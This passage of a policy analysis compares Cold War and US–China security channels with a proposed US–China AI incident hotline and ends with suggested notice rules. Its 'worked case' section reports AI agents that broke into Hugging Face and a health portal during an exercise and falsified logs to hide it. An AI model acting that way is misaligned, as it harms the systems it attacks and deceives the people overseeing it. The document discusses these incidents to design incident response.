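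Brezhnev had good reasons to go ahead. Nixon had visited China in February, and Brezhnev said in April that cancelling would be a gift to the Chinese, according to the Nixon Foundation. He also wanted trade. Shevchenko added that arms limits would give the Soviet Union a "breathing space" in which to narrow its technological gap with the West. If he was right, the gap that CoCom helped to maintain was one reason for Moscow to negotiate. His account is the best evidence from the period that technology restrictions can help talks, but he was only one defector, and both Kissinger and his aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt thought that China mattered most. Harding similarly suspects that Beijing is talking to buy time. Moscow may have done the same, and both sides still got agreements they wanted.

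The two main agreements came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and are known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that neither could protect its whole territory. A country with a complete defence might have thought it could strike first and survive retaliation. The other agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines and the United States up to 44.

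The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, was suspicious of the generous American terms. "There must be some angle," he told Kissinger. He had also wondered whether the freeze was meant to stop Soviet submarine building until the Americans had a new submarine ready. Moscow signed because the freeze let it keep larger numbers and because the summit produced a declaration of principles that it badly wanted and read as recognition of its equality as a superpower. In 2026, Chinese newspapers raised much the same suspicion as Dobrynin about an AI slowdown that would leave the American lead in place.

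### Rules for warships

At the same summit, the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which resembles an AI incident channel more closely than SALT does. American and Soviet warships had shadowed each other for years. Captains cut across each other's bows, and pilots dived at ships. In 1967 an American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970.

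Naval officers did nearly all the negotiating for the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that they needed only two nine-day sessions because they held practical discussions away from political attention. FAS dates the Washington session to 17 May 1972, nine days after Nixon announced the mining of Haiphong.

The agreement tells captains and pilots how to behave when they meet on or over the high seas:

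- Ships keep well clear of each other to avoid a collision. A ship that is watching a formation stays at a safe distance and does not get in its way.
- Crews use agreed signals, by flag, light or radio, to say what they are about to do. A carrier signals that it is starting to launch aircraft, and ships on exercise warn others that submarines are below.
- Nobody simulates an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
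- Each government normally gives three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.

After an incident, the navies exchange information through the naval attachés at their embassies. Once a year, a delegation from one navy visits the other to review the incidents. The agreement does not limit how many ships either side may have or where on the high seas they may sail. A 1973 protocol also protects civilian ships from simulated attacks.

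Historian David Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the annual reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980, four months after the invasion, the USS Harlan County was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted eight incidents in which Soviet ships and aircraft harassed it or otherwise broke the rules. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review in Moscow, which Pentagon officials had already thought of moving to Vienna. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that Moscow could claim a postponement breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the violations. The Americans went, but they declined the lavish outings that had been part of earlier visits. This offended their hosts, who kept pointing out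 that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The Reagan administration continued the reviews and the modest hospitality. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, and in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home improvement store in Virginia. Navy Secretary John Lehman, who wanted a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet navy, said after the 1983 review that the agreement had "worked very well". When the Americans raised a pattern of harassment, it stopped, and they in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

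The agreement lasted partly because each navy had sailors at risk every week and could see the benefit. The officers also knew the subject, could order their captains to comply and had no reason to discuss anything else. Washington expressed anger by cancelling dinners, which did no harm to the work. In the AI Dialogue, by contrast, trade officials have so far been in charge and specialists have been scarce.

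Regular meetings do not solve every dispute. Getting a government to give up a radar station or a missile is much harder than telling a pilot to keep his distance. SALT I led to a permanent commission in which the two governments discussed suspected violations. After his 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev, Reagan complained in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, that years of such efforts had failed to correct Soviet conduct.

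### Trade and emigration

Nixon and Kissinger treated better trade terms as a reward for progress on other issues. In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement that would have given Soviet goods the same tariffs as goods from most other countries. Congress then passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974, which denied those tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration. Senator Henry Jackson wanted Moscow to let more Jews leave. Congress also capped new government credits for the Soviet Union at $300 million, when Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion, according to *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, an encyclopedia entry.

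Kissinger negotiated an informal compromise with Jackson in October 1974, but Moscow rejected its terms in January 1975, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the official American record. The trade agreement never took effect. While the bills were before Congress, Dobrynin had told Kissinger that Moscow wanted trade but would accept no "discrimination or interference in our internal affairs", according to a record in the University of Maryland Digital Archive. Chinese objections to the American terms for the H200 were similar.

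The arms talks continued after the trade agreement collapsed in January 1975. Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford had agreed on the outline of a new treaty in Vladivostok in November 1974, with negotiations to resume in Geneva the following January (Atomic Archive, *Vladivostok Agreement*, 1974). On 15 January Dobrynin had lunch with Kissinger and Vice-President Nelson Rockefeller. His report, *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1975), records that Brezhnev had urged both sides to press for progress on everything else, and that Ford agreed.

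Kissinger also told Dobrynin that he would not say so too clearly in public. He wanted Congress to worry that the trade dispute might damage the whole relationship, and to change the law as a result. American speeches that month therefore made the talks seem in more danger than they were. China's public threats over the November 2026 chip rule may also overstate the danger to talks.

This case is relevant to the chip restrictions now before Congress. Moscow kept negotiating with Ford because it blamed the senators for the amendment, which Ford and Kissinger had opposed. Bessent's Treasury, by contrast, helped write the rule on rented chips, so Chinese officials have less reason to excuse the American officials they negotiate with.

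The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which tied trade benefits to emigration, had poor results at first because emigration fell and the trade agreement was lost. Jewish emigration later rose in periods when Moscow wanted American trade. It reached 213,042 in 1990, but by then Gorbachev was also relaxing many other controls.

### Afghanistan and the missiles in Europe

The Vladivostok outline took more than four years to become a treaty, mainly because the two sides disagreed over whether to count a Soviet bomber and American cruise missiles. President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty, SALT II, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It set equal limits on long-range missiles and bombers.

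On 3 January 1980, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II treaty. The White House (1980) said the invasion made consideration of the treaty "inappropriate at this time", though Carter still thought ratifying it would serve American security. The Senate never voted. Some senators and officials believed the treaty had been close to failing before the invasion, according to a newspaper report in the CIA's files (1980). A group of 19 senators had written to Carter with serious concerns about it. The invasion may therefore have ended the chances of a treaty that was already in trouble.

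After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter shelved SALT II, cut grain sales and tightened controls on technology exports, all in the same week. The invasion caused both the trade restrictions and the halt in arms control, so their timing does not show that one led to the other. Similarly, the timing of the long gap in US–China AI talks does not by itself show that chip export controls caused it.

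Even then, contact continued, and preliminary talks on shorter-range missiles began in Geneva in October 1980. SALT II never came into force, but Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* notes that each government had a duty under international law not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Washington broadly kept to its limits until late 1986.

In the next crisis, over new American missiles in Western Europe, Moscow itself broke off the talks. NATO had decided in December 1979 to station the missiles while offering to negotiate over them. Some could reach Soviet territory in roughly ten minutes. On 23 November 1983, as the first missiles arrived in West Germany, the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks. Within weeks Moscow also refused to set a date for more talks on long-range weapons, and said it would return only if NATO removed the missiles.

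NATO kept the missiles, and the Soviet negotiators returned in March 1985, after almost sixteen months. By then Moscow was more worried about Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space, which it could hope to restrain only through talks. The walkout had gained it nothing. In terms of the bargaining example, Moscow had used the talks as leverage when the other side valued the missiles more. The US and Soviet governments still completed the hotline upgrade during the walkout.

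### The Toshiba scandal and the missile treaty

In 1987 American investigators established that Toshiba, a Japanese manufacturer, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms company, had helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers. According to Mastanduno (2025), the companies had sold it advanced milling machinery in violation of CoCom's rules, and the new submarines were much harder for NATO to track. Specialists have since argued about how much the machinery contributed, because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before it arrived.

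Members of Congress were furious, and several smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. They mainly blamed the companies and the allied governments that had failed to stop them. On 8 December of the same year, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from each side watched.

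By then, Washington had refused CoCom exceptions for the Soviet Union for almost eight years. The two governments therefore reached the treaty under the strictest controls since the 1950s, and after a scandal much like the one over Megaspeed. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and Reagan wanted to eliminate a whole class of them, and neither needed to settle the embargo first.

### What stopped the talks

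In May 1972, the Indian journalist Girilal Jain found it "remarkable" that Nixon's visit to Moscow was going ahead, and recalled two earlier visits that had been called off because of a crisis. The main shocks are listed below, with the 1960s cases taken from Jain's *Mr Nixon's Mission to Moscow*.

| Date | Shock | Effect on negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| May 1960 | Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane | Khrushchev broke up the Paris summit |
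| August 1968 | Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia | President Lyndon Johnson dropped his trip to Moscow; SALT began 15 months later |
| May 1972 | US mines Haiphong harbour | Summit went ahead; SALT I signed |
| January 1975 | Trade agreement collapses | Arms talks resumed the same month |
| December 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Carter shelved SALT II |
| November 1983 | American missiles arrive in Europe | Moscow walked out for almost 16 months |
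| 1987 | Toshiba–Kongsberg scandal | INF Treaty signed in December |

Military acts, rather than either of the two trade disputes, caused all four breaks in the talks. But military action did not always end talks, which continued after the mining of Haiphong. Much depended on how badly the injured side wanted to meet. If the pattern holds for Washington and Beijing, a clash over Taiwan would threaten the AI talks much more than a new chip rule would.

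The table can't show that export controls were harmless. CoCom operated throughout, so it can't explain why Moscow left the talks in 1983 and returned in 1985, but it could still have lowered trust the whole time and kept some agreements from ever being proposed. The Cold War offers no period without controls for comparison. However, Moscow repeatedly made serious security agreements with a rival that was restricting its technology, which rules out the strong claim that governments will not do so.

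### Where the comparison fails

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other regardless of who struck first, so both gave up little by freezing their forces under SALT. In AI the United States is ahead, and a freeze would keep China behind. This difference weakens SALT as a precedent much more than it weakens the hotline, because the two countries wanted a reliable line in 1963 even though the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union.

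SALT also depended on satellites. Missile silos take months to dig and stay in place, so each side could count the other's launchers from space without permission. Satellites cannot count copies of an AI model or see what a data centre is training, so an AI agreement would be far harder to verify. The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not need satellites because both crews were present at every incident and could bring their own evidence to the annual review. By contrast, the United States might never learn that an AI agent had escaped from a Chinese laboratory unless Beijing disclosed it.

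The US and Soviet navies owned their ships and could discipline their captains. But private companies build the most capable AI models, and in the United States they also make most of the decisions about those models. Bessent therefore can't vouch for a developer's behavior as confidently as an admiral can for his fleet's. Companies also risk losing customers if they admit to an accident. The Toshiba case shows how readily private firms can put a sale ahead of a security rule.

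CoCom's restrictions also had little effect on the weapons under negotiation. The Soviet Union already had its missiles, and an embargo on computers could not take them away. Chips, however, are the main input to the AI systems that Washington and Beijing are discussing, so changing the chip rules changes how dangerous each side's models can become. CoCom officials also made their decisions privately in Paris, whereas BIS announces its rules publicly, sometimes three days before a summit, so Beijing has to respond in public to restrictions that Moscow could often ignore.

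The largest difference may be trade. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* points out that the Soviet economy was mostly isolated from the West, while China's is closely integrated with it. The exceptions that CoCom approved in 1977 were worth less than a tenth of the licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in a single quarter of 2026, not adjusted for inflation. Washington had little trade to offer Moscow or withhold from it, and Moscow had few ways to retaliate. China can retaliate against chip controls by restricting rare earth exports. A chip dispute could then grow into a trade war and end the AI talks, since the same officials handle both.

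## Precedents from earlier US–China security channels

In 1998, the United States and China signed an agreement to discuss encounters between their navies, 26 years after the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for such encounters. The United States and China have since held official talks on hacking, climate change and nuclear weapons. Beijing has suspended talks on each of these subjects, including naval encounters, at least once. Its reasons show the kinds of pressure an AI incident channel would have to withstand.

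### The maritime agreement and the Hainan collision

The US and Chinese defence ministers, William Cohen and Chi Haotian, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement on 19 January 1998, four years after a confrontation in the Yellow Sea. The aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk had sent planes to track a Chinese submarine, and Chinese fighters flew within sight of them. An American military official in Beijing was later warned that China would shoot to kill next time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Encounters Routine for U.S. Patrol Missions*.

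The agreement is about four pages long. It provides for "a stable channel for consultations" (quoted in UNCLOS Debate, *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*). Unlike the US–Soviet agreement, it sets no rules for captains or pilots. Either government can leave on three months' notice, according to the text in The World and Japan Database (1998).

Its first serious test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, was lost at sea. The damaged EP-3 landed without clearance at a Chinese naval airfield, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days.

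After a US and a Chinese aircraft collided in April 2001, the American embassy asked for a meeting at the Foreign Ministry as soon as possible and at first got no response, according to a diplomat's recollection in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016). Attempts at a higher level failed too. *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), a Congressional Research Service study for Congress, reports that Beijing announced the collision about 13 hours after it happened and blamed the Americans, and that an American officer first saw the US crew more than 60 hours after they had landed.

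Nobody used the 1998 agreement, and its scope may not be the reason. The Los Angeles Times reported that it covered mostly warships, but its text refers to "maritime and air forces", and a Pentagon spokesman said four days after the collision that it dealt with aviation and was in force. The Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2001) also quotes him as saying that contacts had "pretty much stuck to the diplomatic channels". When the two sides met on 18 April to discuss the collision, Beijing chose not to use the agreement and put its Foreign Ministry in charge, although the Pentagon led the American delegation.

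Some analysts suspected that the Chinese navy had misled its own leaders about the cause of the collision, but the Congressional Research Service found more signs that President Jiang Zemin and his diplomats were in control throughout. In either case, an accident channel works best when both sides want to find out what happened, but Beijing had already assigned blame and was demanding an apology. The collision also did not come from a lack of warning, since Washington had formally protested about dangerous interceptions in December 2000.

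The agreement was more useful after the crisis. The two militaries held a special meeting under it in Guam in September 2001, and their annual meeting in Shanghai the following April took place in a "professional and cooperative atmosphere", according to the Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002). The talks were continuing in November 2015, according to U.S. Pacific Air Forces' *U.S., China Conclude Bilateral Maritime Talks* (2015).

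### The cyber agreement of 2015

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking into American companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel, to steal trade secrets. China responded by suspending a working group on cyber issues that the two governments had started in 2013. In September 2015, under a much greater threat, it accepted a much more specific agreement on the same subject.

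In April 2015, President Barack Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies that profited from hacking. That summer, news reports said he was ready to use it against Chinese state companies and senior officials. Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September for his first state visit. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief, that the sanctions would have overshadowed the visit, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate. After an all-night meeting, the two sides reported "substantial agreement" and the White House put the sanctions on hold, according to Fortune (2015).

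Obama and Xi announced the terms on 25 September 2015, which the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) sets out:

- Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its companies compete.
- Each would respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity, and would report on its investigations.
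- Ministers would meet by the end of the year and twice a year after that, to review how quickly and how well each side had responded.
- A hotline would deal with disputes over such requests.

The White House text named four Chinese ministries and agencies that would take part, and put the US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security in joint charge of the American side. The 2026 texts on the AI incident channel don't name any participants. Even with its participants named, the cyber hotline took eleven months to set up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* says that officials held rounds of talks in December 2015 and June 2016 and practised with simulated incidents, and that China's Ministry of Public Security reported in August 2016 that the line was running. If the AI channel took as long, it would open in August 2027.

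The pledge on theft had deliberate limits. Spying for national security remained acceptable, so a hacker who stole a navigation system's design could claim a military purpose even if a Chinese manufacturer later used the design. The word "knowingly" in the pledge also let a government say it had not known what its contractors were doing.

### What happened to the hacking

The best measurements come from the American security company FireEye. *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 262 successful break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or worked for it. Of the break-ins, 182 affected networks in the United States, and almost all the rest were in 25 other countries. The figures below combine FireEye's counts, taken from FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), with those in The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying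 on the West*.

| Time | Active Chinese intrusions |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 |
| Early 2015 | Just over 30 |
| Around the agreement, September 2015 | About two dozen |
| May 2016 | Fewer than five |

On these figures, about 70 per cent of the fall came before the agreement, and the largest drop was in 2014. A 2016 Reuters report in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, instead placed the most dramatic drop in the summer of 2015, just before Xi's visit.

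The agreement can't have caused a decline that began more than a year earlier. American pressure might have caused it, because the Justice Department charged the five officers in May 2014 and FireEye dates the start of the decline to the middle of that year. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, attributed the decline to the charges, the threat of sanctions and the embarrassment caused by his company's 2013 report on a Chinese army hacking unit.

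Xi was also reorganising the armed forces at the time and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain. According to Lawfare, an American legal publication, FireEye's report gives these reforms the main role. The Cipher Brief goes further and argues that China only agreed to stop operations it no longer wanted, which probably understates how much the promise required of Xi. CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement* points out that commercial hacking earned the army private income, so Xi had to take that income from his own officers to keep his word.

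Some of the apparent decline may have been hacking that Americans no longer detected. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing was moving the work from the army's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security. Chinese groups also turned to targets in Russia, Japan and South Korea.

The reforms explain the timing and breadth of the decline fairly well, since hacking also fell in countries that had not threatened China. They don't explain why Xi made a public promise about a practice China had always denied, which the threat of sanctions before his visit explains much better.

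### Accusations of breach

By 2017 security companies were again reporting Chinese attacks on American businesses. Researchers cited by SC Media said the attacks violated both the letter and the spirit of the agreement. In November 2018, according to the South China Morning Post, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but that attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) also reported continuing Chinese activity at lower volumes than before the agreement.

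A month after Joyce spoke, the Justice Department charged more Chinese hackers and said their hacking had broken the 2015 commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Britain accused China of breaking a similar promise to London (*UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*).

But The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that clearly broke the agreement's terms. It argued that China had used the leeway in the wording, and that the word "knowingly" may have encouraged hackers to make their links to the state easier to deny. Most operations that American agencies detected targeted defence contractors or technology companies that also served governments, where a national security motive was plausible. The two governments had no agreed way to determine the real motive.

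Segal and Laskai also suggest that the trade war weakened Beijing's reasons to comply. The Trump administration had limited Chinese investment, shut out Chinese telecoms companies and imposed tariffs, so Chinese officials may have decided that they had little to gain from keeping the promise. If so, economic pressure helped Washington get the agreement and later helped undo it. Chip controls could likewise make China less willing to comply with an AI agreement that both governments had already signed.

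### Taiwan and the suspensions of 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. China considers Taiwan its territory and treats visits by senior foreign politicians as support for Taiwanese independence. On 5 August the Chinese Foreign Ministry cancelled three military exchanges, including the annual meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. It also suspended cooperation in five other areas, including drug control, crime and climate change.

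Beijing had closed the forum for preventing accidents at sea and in the air while its forces were firing missiles around Taiwan. It also suspended climate talks, although climate change threatens China too. John Kerry, the American climate envoy, complained that the suspension punished the whole world. A shared danger is evidently not enough to keep a channel open, which weakens one of the main arguments for expecting AI talks to survive a crisis.

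Xi agreed to reopen the climate talks when he met Biden in Bali on 14 November 2022, but the two presidents agreed to restore military contacts only a year later, at Woodside in November 2023. As a result, the main defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 and the maritime meetings in April 2024, 20 months after Beijing had cancelled them. Washington lifted no sanction and made no public concession on Taiwan to get the military talks back.

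### The balloon and the sanctioned minister

An American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, after it had crossed the country. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China's Defence Ministry said on 9 February that it had declined the call because the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for talks, though news reports often describe the call as unanswered.

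The telephone line was working, but China's leaders regarded taking the call as a political favour and declined it. Washington also used contact as a signal that week, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon.

In March 2023 China appointed a new defence minister, Li Shangfu. The United States had sanctioned him in 2018 for buying Russian fighters and missiles when he ran the army's procurement department. Beijing had responded by recalling its navy chief from a visit to the United States and postponing talks between the two countries' military staffs. In 2023 it refused an American request for Li to meet the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, at a conference in Singapore that June, and said that Washington should first show sincerity and correct its mistakes.

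American officials replied, correctly, that the sanctions did not stop Austin from meeting Li on official business, but Beijing objected more to the insult than to any legal obstacle. Biden said in May that lifting the sanctions was under negotiation, and the State Department denied it a day later. The dispute ended only when China removed Li from office in October, for reasons unrelated to the United States. Austin met Li's successor, Dong Jun, in Singapore in May 2024.

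### Nuclear talks, 2023 to 2024

American and Chinese arms-control officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for their first such talks in almost five years. The Americans wanted China to explain its growing nuclear arsenal and proposed practical steps such as advance notice of missile launches. They later complained that China had given no substantive response.

On 17 July 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that it had put off any new round of nuclear arms control talks because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. A State Department spokesman accused China of following Russia, which had also refused to discuss nuclear weapons while other disputes continued. The arms sales may have been partly an excuse, since China had not wanted to reveal much about its arsenal and lost little by stopping.

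The break was also incomplete, because Beijing continued to take individual steps that served its interests after it suspended the forum. In September 2024 China notified the United States before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific, the kind of step the Americans had proposed. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons followed in November.

### Which pressure closed channels and which produced an agreement

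| Date | Pressure or shock | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | NATO bombs China's embassy in Belgrade | Suspended military contacts until January 2000 |
| April 2001 | Aircraft collision off Hainan | Kept the matter with its diplomats and out of the maritime forum |
| May 2014 | US charges five army officers | Suspended the cyber working group |
| Summer 2015 | Threat of sanctions before a state visit | Negotiated the cyber agreement |
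| September 2018 | Sanctions on Li Shangfu and his department | Postponed military staff talks |
| August 2022 | Pelosi visits Taiwan | Cancelled or suspended eight exchanges |
| February 2023 | US shoots down the balloon | Declined the defence call |
| May 2023 | Sanctions on Li remain | Refused a defence ministers' meeting |
| July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | Suspended nuclear talks |

Taiwan, violent incidents and measures against named officials account for all the refusals in the table. Beijing did not cite chip controls for any of them. Xi agreed to restart the climate talks five weeks after Washington imposed its first broad chip controls in October 2022, and the nuclear talks opened 20 days after Washington tightened them in October 2023. Beijing may have had reasons for a suspension that it did not state, and resentment over chips may have made some of the refusals easier. But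 if the controls were a strong reason to cut channels, Beijing had a good opportunity to do so after each of these two rounds.

The only success, in 2015, came from a threat of sanctions that Washington had not yet imposed. Xi could avoid them by making a promise before a fixed date, and he was already cutting back the practice he promised to end. By contrast, Washington had already charged the five officers, and no promise from Beijing was likely to get those charges dropped.

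By that standard, the chip controls are poor leverage for an AI agreement. BIS has already imposed them, and Washington has not said which safety commitment would bring relief. To copy the 2015 method, Washington would have to threaten a new restriction, say which AI safety steps by Beijing would prevent it, and be willing to drop it. Even then, one success does not show that the method would work again, especially on behaviour China had no other reason to change.

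### Why Beijing distrusts hotlines

Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior White House official for Asia, complained in 2021 that hotlines to Beijing had rung in empty rooms. Chinese officials and scholars justify leaving them unanswered by arguing that a hotline would make American patrols near China safer and so allow Washington to send more of them. American ships and aircraft already patrol close to China far more often than Chinese ones approach the American mainland. Chinese officials have compared a hotline to a seat belt for a speeding driver. In Singapore in June 2023, Li said that the best way to prevent accidents was for other countries' warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace.

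The number of accidents depends on how many encounters there are and on the chance that each goes wrong. If a hotline halves that chance but the United States responds by more than doubling its patrols, accidents will still increase.

The United States replies that the patrols are lawful in international waters and airspace and would continue without a hotline. Austin told the Singapore conference that dialogue was a necessity and not a reward. The record mostly supports the claim that patrols would continue. Washington resumed surveillance flights near China on 7 May 2001, while its damaged EP-3 was still on Hainan. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft between the autumns of 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade, and the maritime meetings were suspended for over half that time. Closing the channel evidently did not stop the patrols,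 but a Chinese officer could argue that they might have come closer or more often with a reliable hotline, and nobody can rule that out.

The argument that crisis channels encourage risk-taking is weaker for AI. Developers decide how quickly to build and release models mainly in response to customers and competitors, and few would take greater risks because two governments had a hotline. The risk also comes from both countries, since an AI agent can escape in either, whereas one country does nearly all the approaching in military encounters.

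Chinese officials might still worry that Washington would use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, for example after American software broke into a Chinese power company. American officials could have the same suspicion about a call from Beijing. The 2015 agreement had this weakness too, because neither government could prove what the other had known or intended.

### An AI channel in a crisis

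Beijing is most likely to refuse a call during a confrontation over Taiwan, which is also when an escaped AI agent would be easiest to mistake for an attack. An AI channel that depends on good relations would therefore fail when the two countries needed it most. Whether a call is answered depends largely on who has the authority to take it. In 2001 and 2023, senior leaders decided whether to talk, and for them any contact was a political statement. Technical staff with standing permission to take a call and confirm the facts would not have to ask a minister whether relations were good enough to respond.

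The present arrangements, which rely on senior figures and trade negotiators, are closer to the ones that failed. If Washington sanctioned a Chinese official responsible for answering the AI channel, it could unintentionally close that channel, as it did with Li.

Responding quickly will be difficult even with goodwill on both sides. In 2001 the American plane was on a Chinese runway, yet Beijing took more than 60 hours to let an American officer see the crew. After an AI incident, the government that receives a call may not know which company's software is involved or whether it is still spreading. It would need a way to confirm that it has received the warning and is investigating, without admitting fault. The 2001 crisis lasted 11 days partly because China demanded an apology before the two sides had agreed on what had happened.

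## What narrow talks could agree on, and what would need checking

American and Chinese officials have mentioned three subjects on which their AI talks could produce concrete results. They have agreed to set up a channel for serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects them to compare methods of testing models before release, and he says the two presidents want humans involved in military decisions. A fourth subject, limits on developing dangerous models, has support among researchers and some developers, but neither government wants it now. Each subject is harder than the one before, because the two sides would have to reveal more and would have more opportunity to cheat.

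Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined which safety work rivals can share without advancing each other's AI capabilities in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They describe four risks. Cooperation could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets from other sensitive fields, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

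By these standards, they judge shared protocols and research on verification easier than joint testing or shared computing facilities. They reached this judgement by reasoning rather than experiment, more than a year before the break-ins of 2026, but the reasoning still holds. Writing shared protocols reveals little if both governments already know what goes into them, whereas joint testing may reveal a lot about how to find out what a model can do.

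### When an incident calls for a notice

A useful incident channel needs rules on how serious an incident must be to report, who reports it and by when. The two governments have published no such rules. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition of an AI incident, so that each country's own reporting system produces information the other can use.

Specialists have proposed different thresholds for using an AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says one likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The American proposal covered incidents that amount to national security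 threats, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

The American wording is the easiest to evade, because each government decides for itself what threatens national security. A threshold based on harm is clearer but slow to apply, since engineers may need weeks to find out what an intruder damaged. Engineers can tell within hours whether Triolo's trigger has been met, but on its own it would produce many trivial notices.

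A workable rule might therefore require a notice when an AI system has broken into computers in the other country without a human instructing it to, if either nobody has confirmed that it has stopped or the target is an essential service provider, such as a hospital, bank or power company. Officials could still send a notice in other cases if the other side might mistake the act for an attack. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes preventing such mistakes as one purpose of the proposed hotline.

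This rule covers accidents, which Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel would be much less reliable for attacks, because a government that ordered one won't announce it.

### A worked case

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA reports that they also falsified logs to hide what they had done. According to OpenAI's incident report and press coverage of it, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Both companies are based in the United States, but Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health data portal, so such accidents can cross borders.

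Suppose the target had been a software platform in Hangzhou. For a week, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders operating from American computers and covering their tracks, which would have looked like the work of an intelligence agency. The US government could not have explained it, because the developer itself didn't know.

A duty to send notices would not have helped during that week, so the channel also has to carry questions. The country under attack could then send the times and internet addresses it has recorded and ask whether any developer recognises them. The deadlines in the table are illustrative.

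| Message | Sender | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Government of the country under attack | As soon as it suspects an AI agent | Times, addresses the intruder used, a short description of its behaviour |
| Company report | Developer, to its own government | 4 hours after it suspects its agents | Start of the test, whether the agents are still running, addresses they used, an engineer on call |
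| First notice | Duty officer of the developer's government | 4 hours after the company report | Known targets, addresses to block, whether the agents have stopped |
| Acknowledgement | Duty officer on the other side | 1 hour | Receipt and a contact, with no comment on fault |
| Updates | Developer's government | Daily until the agents have stopped | Other systems entered, passwords taken, programs left behind |
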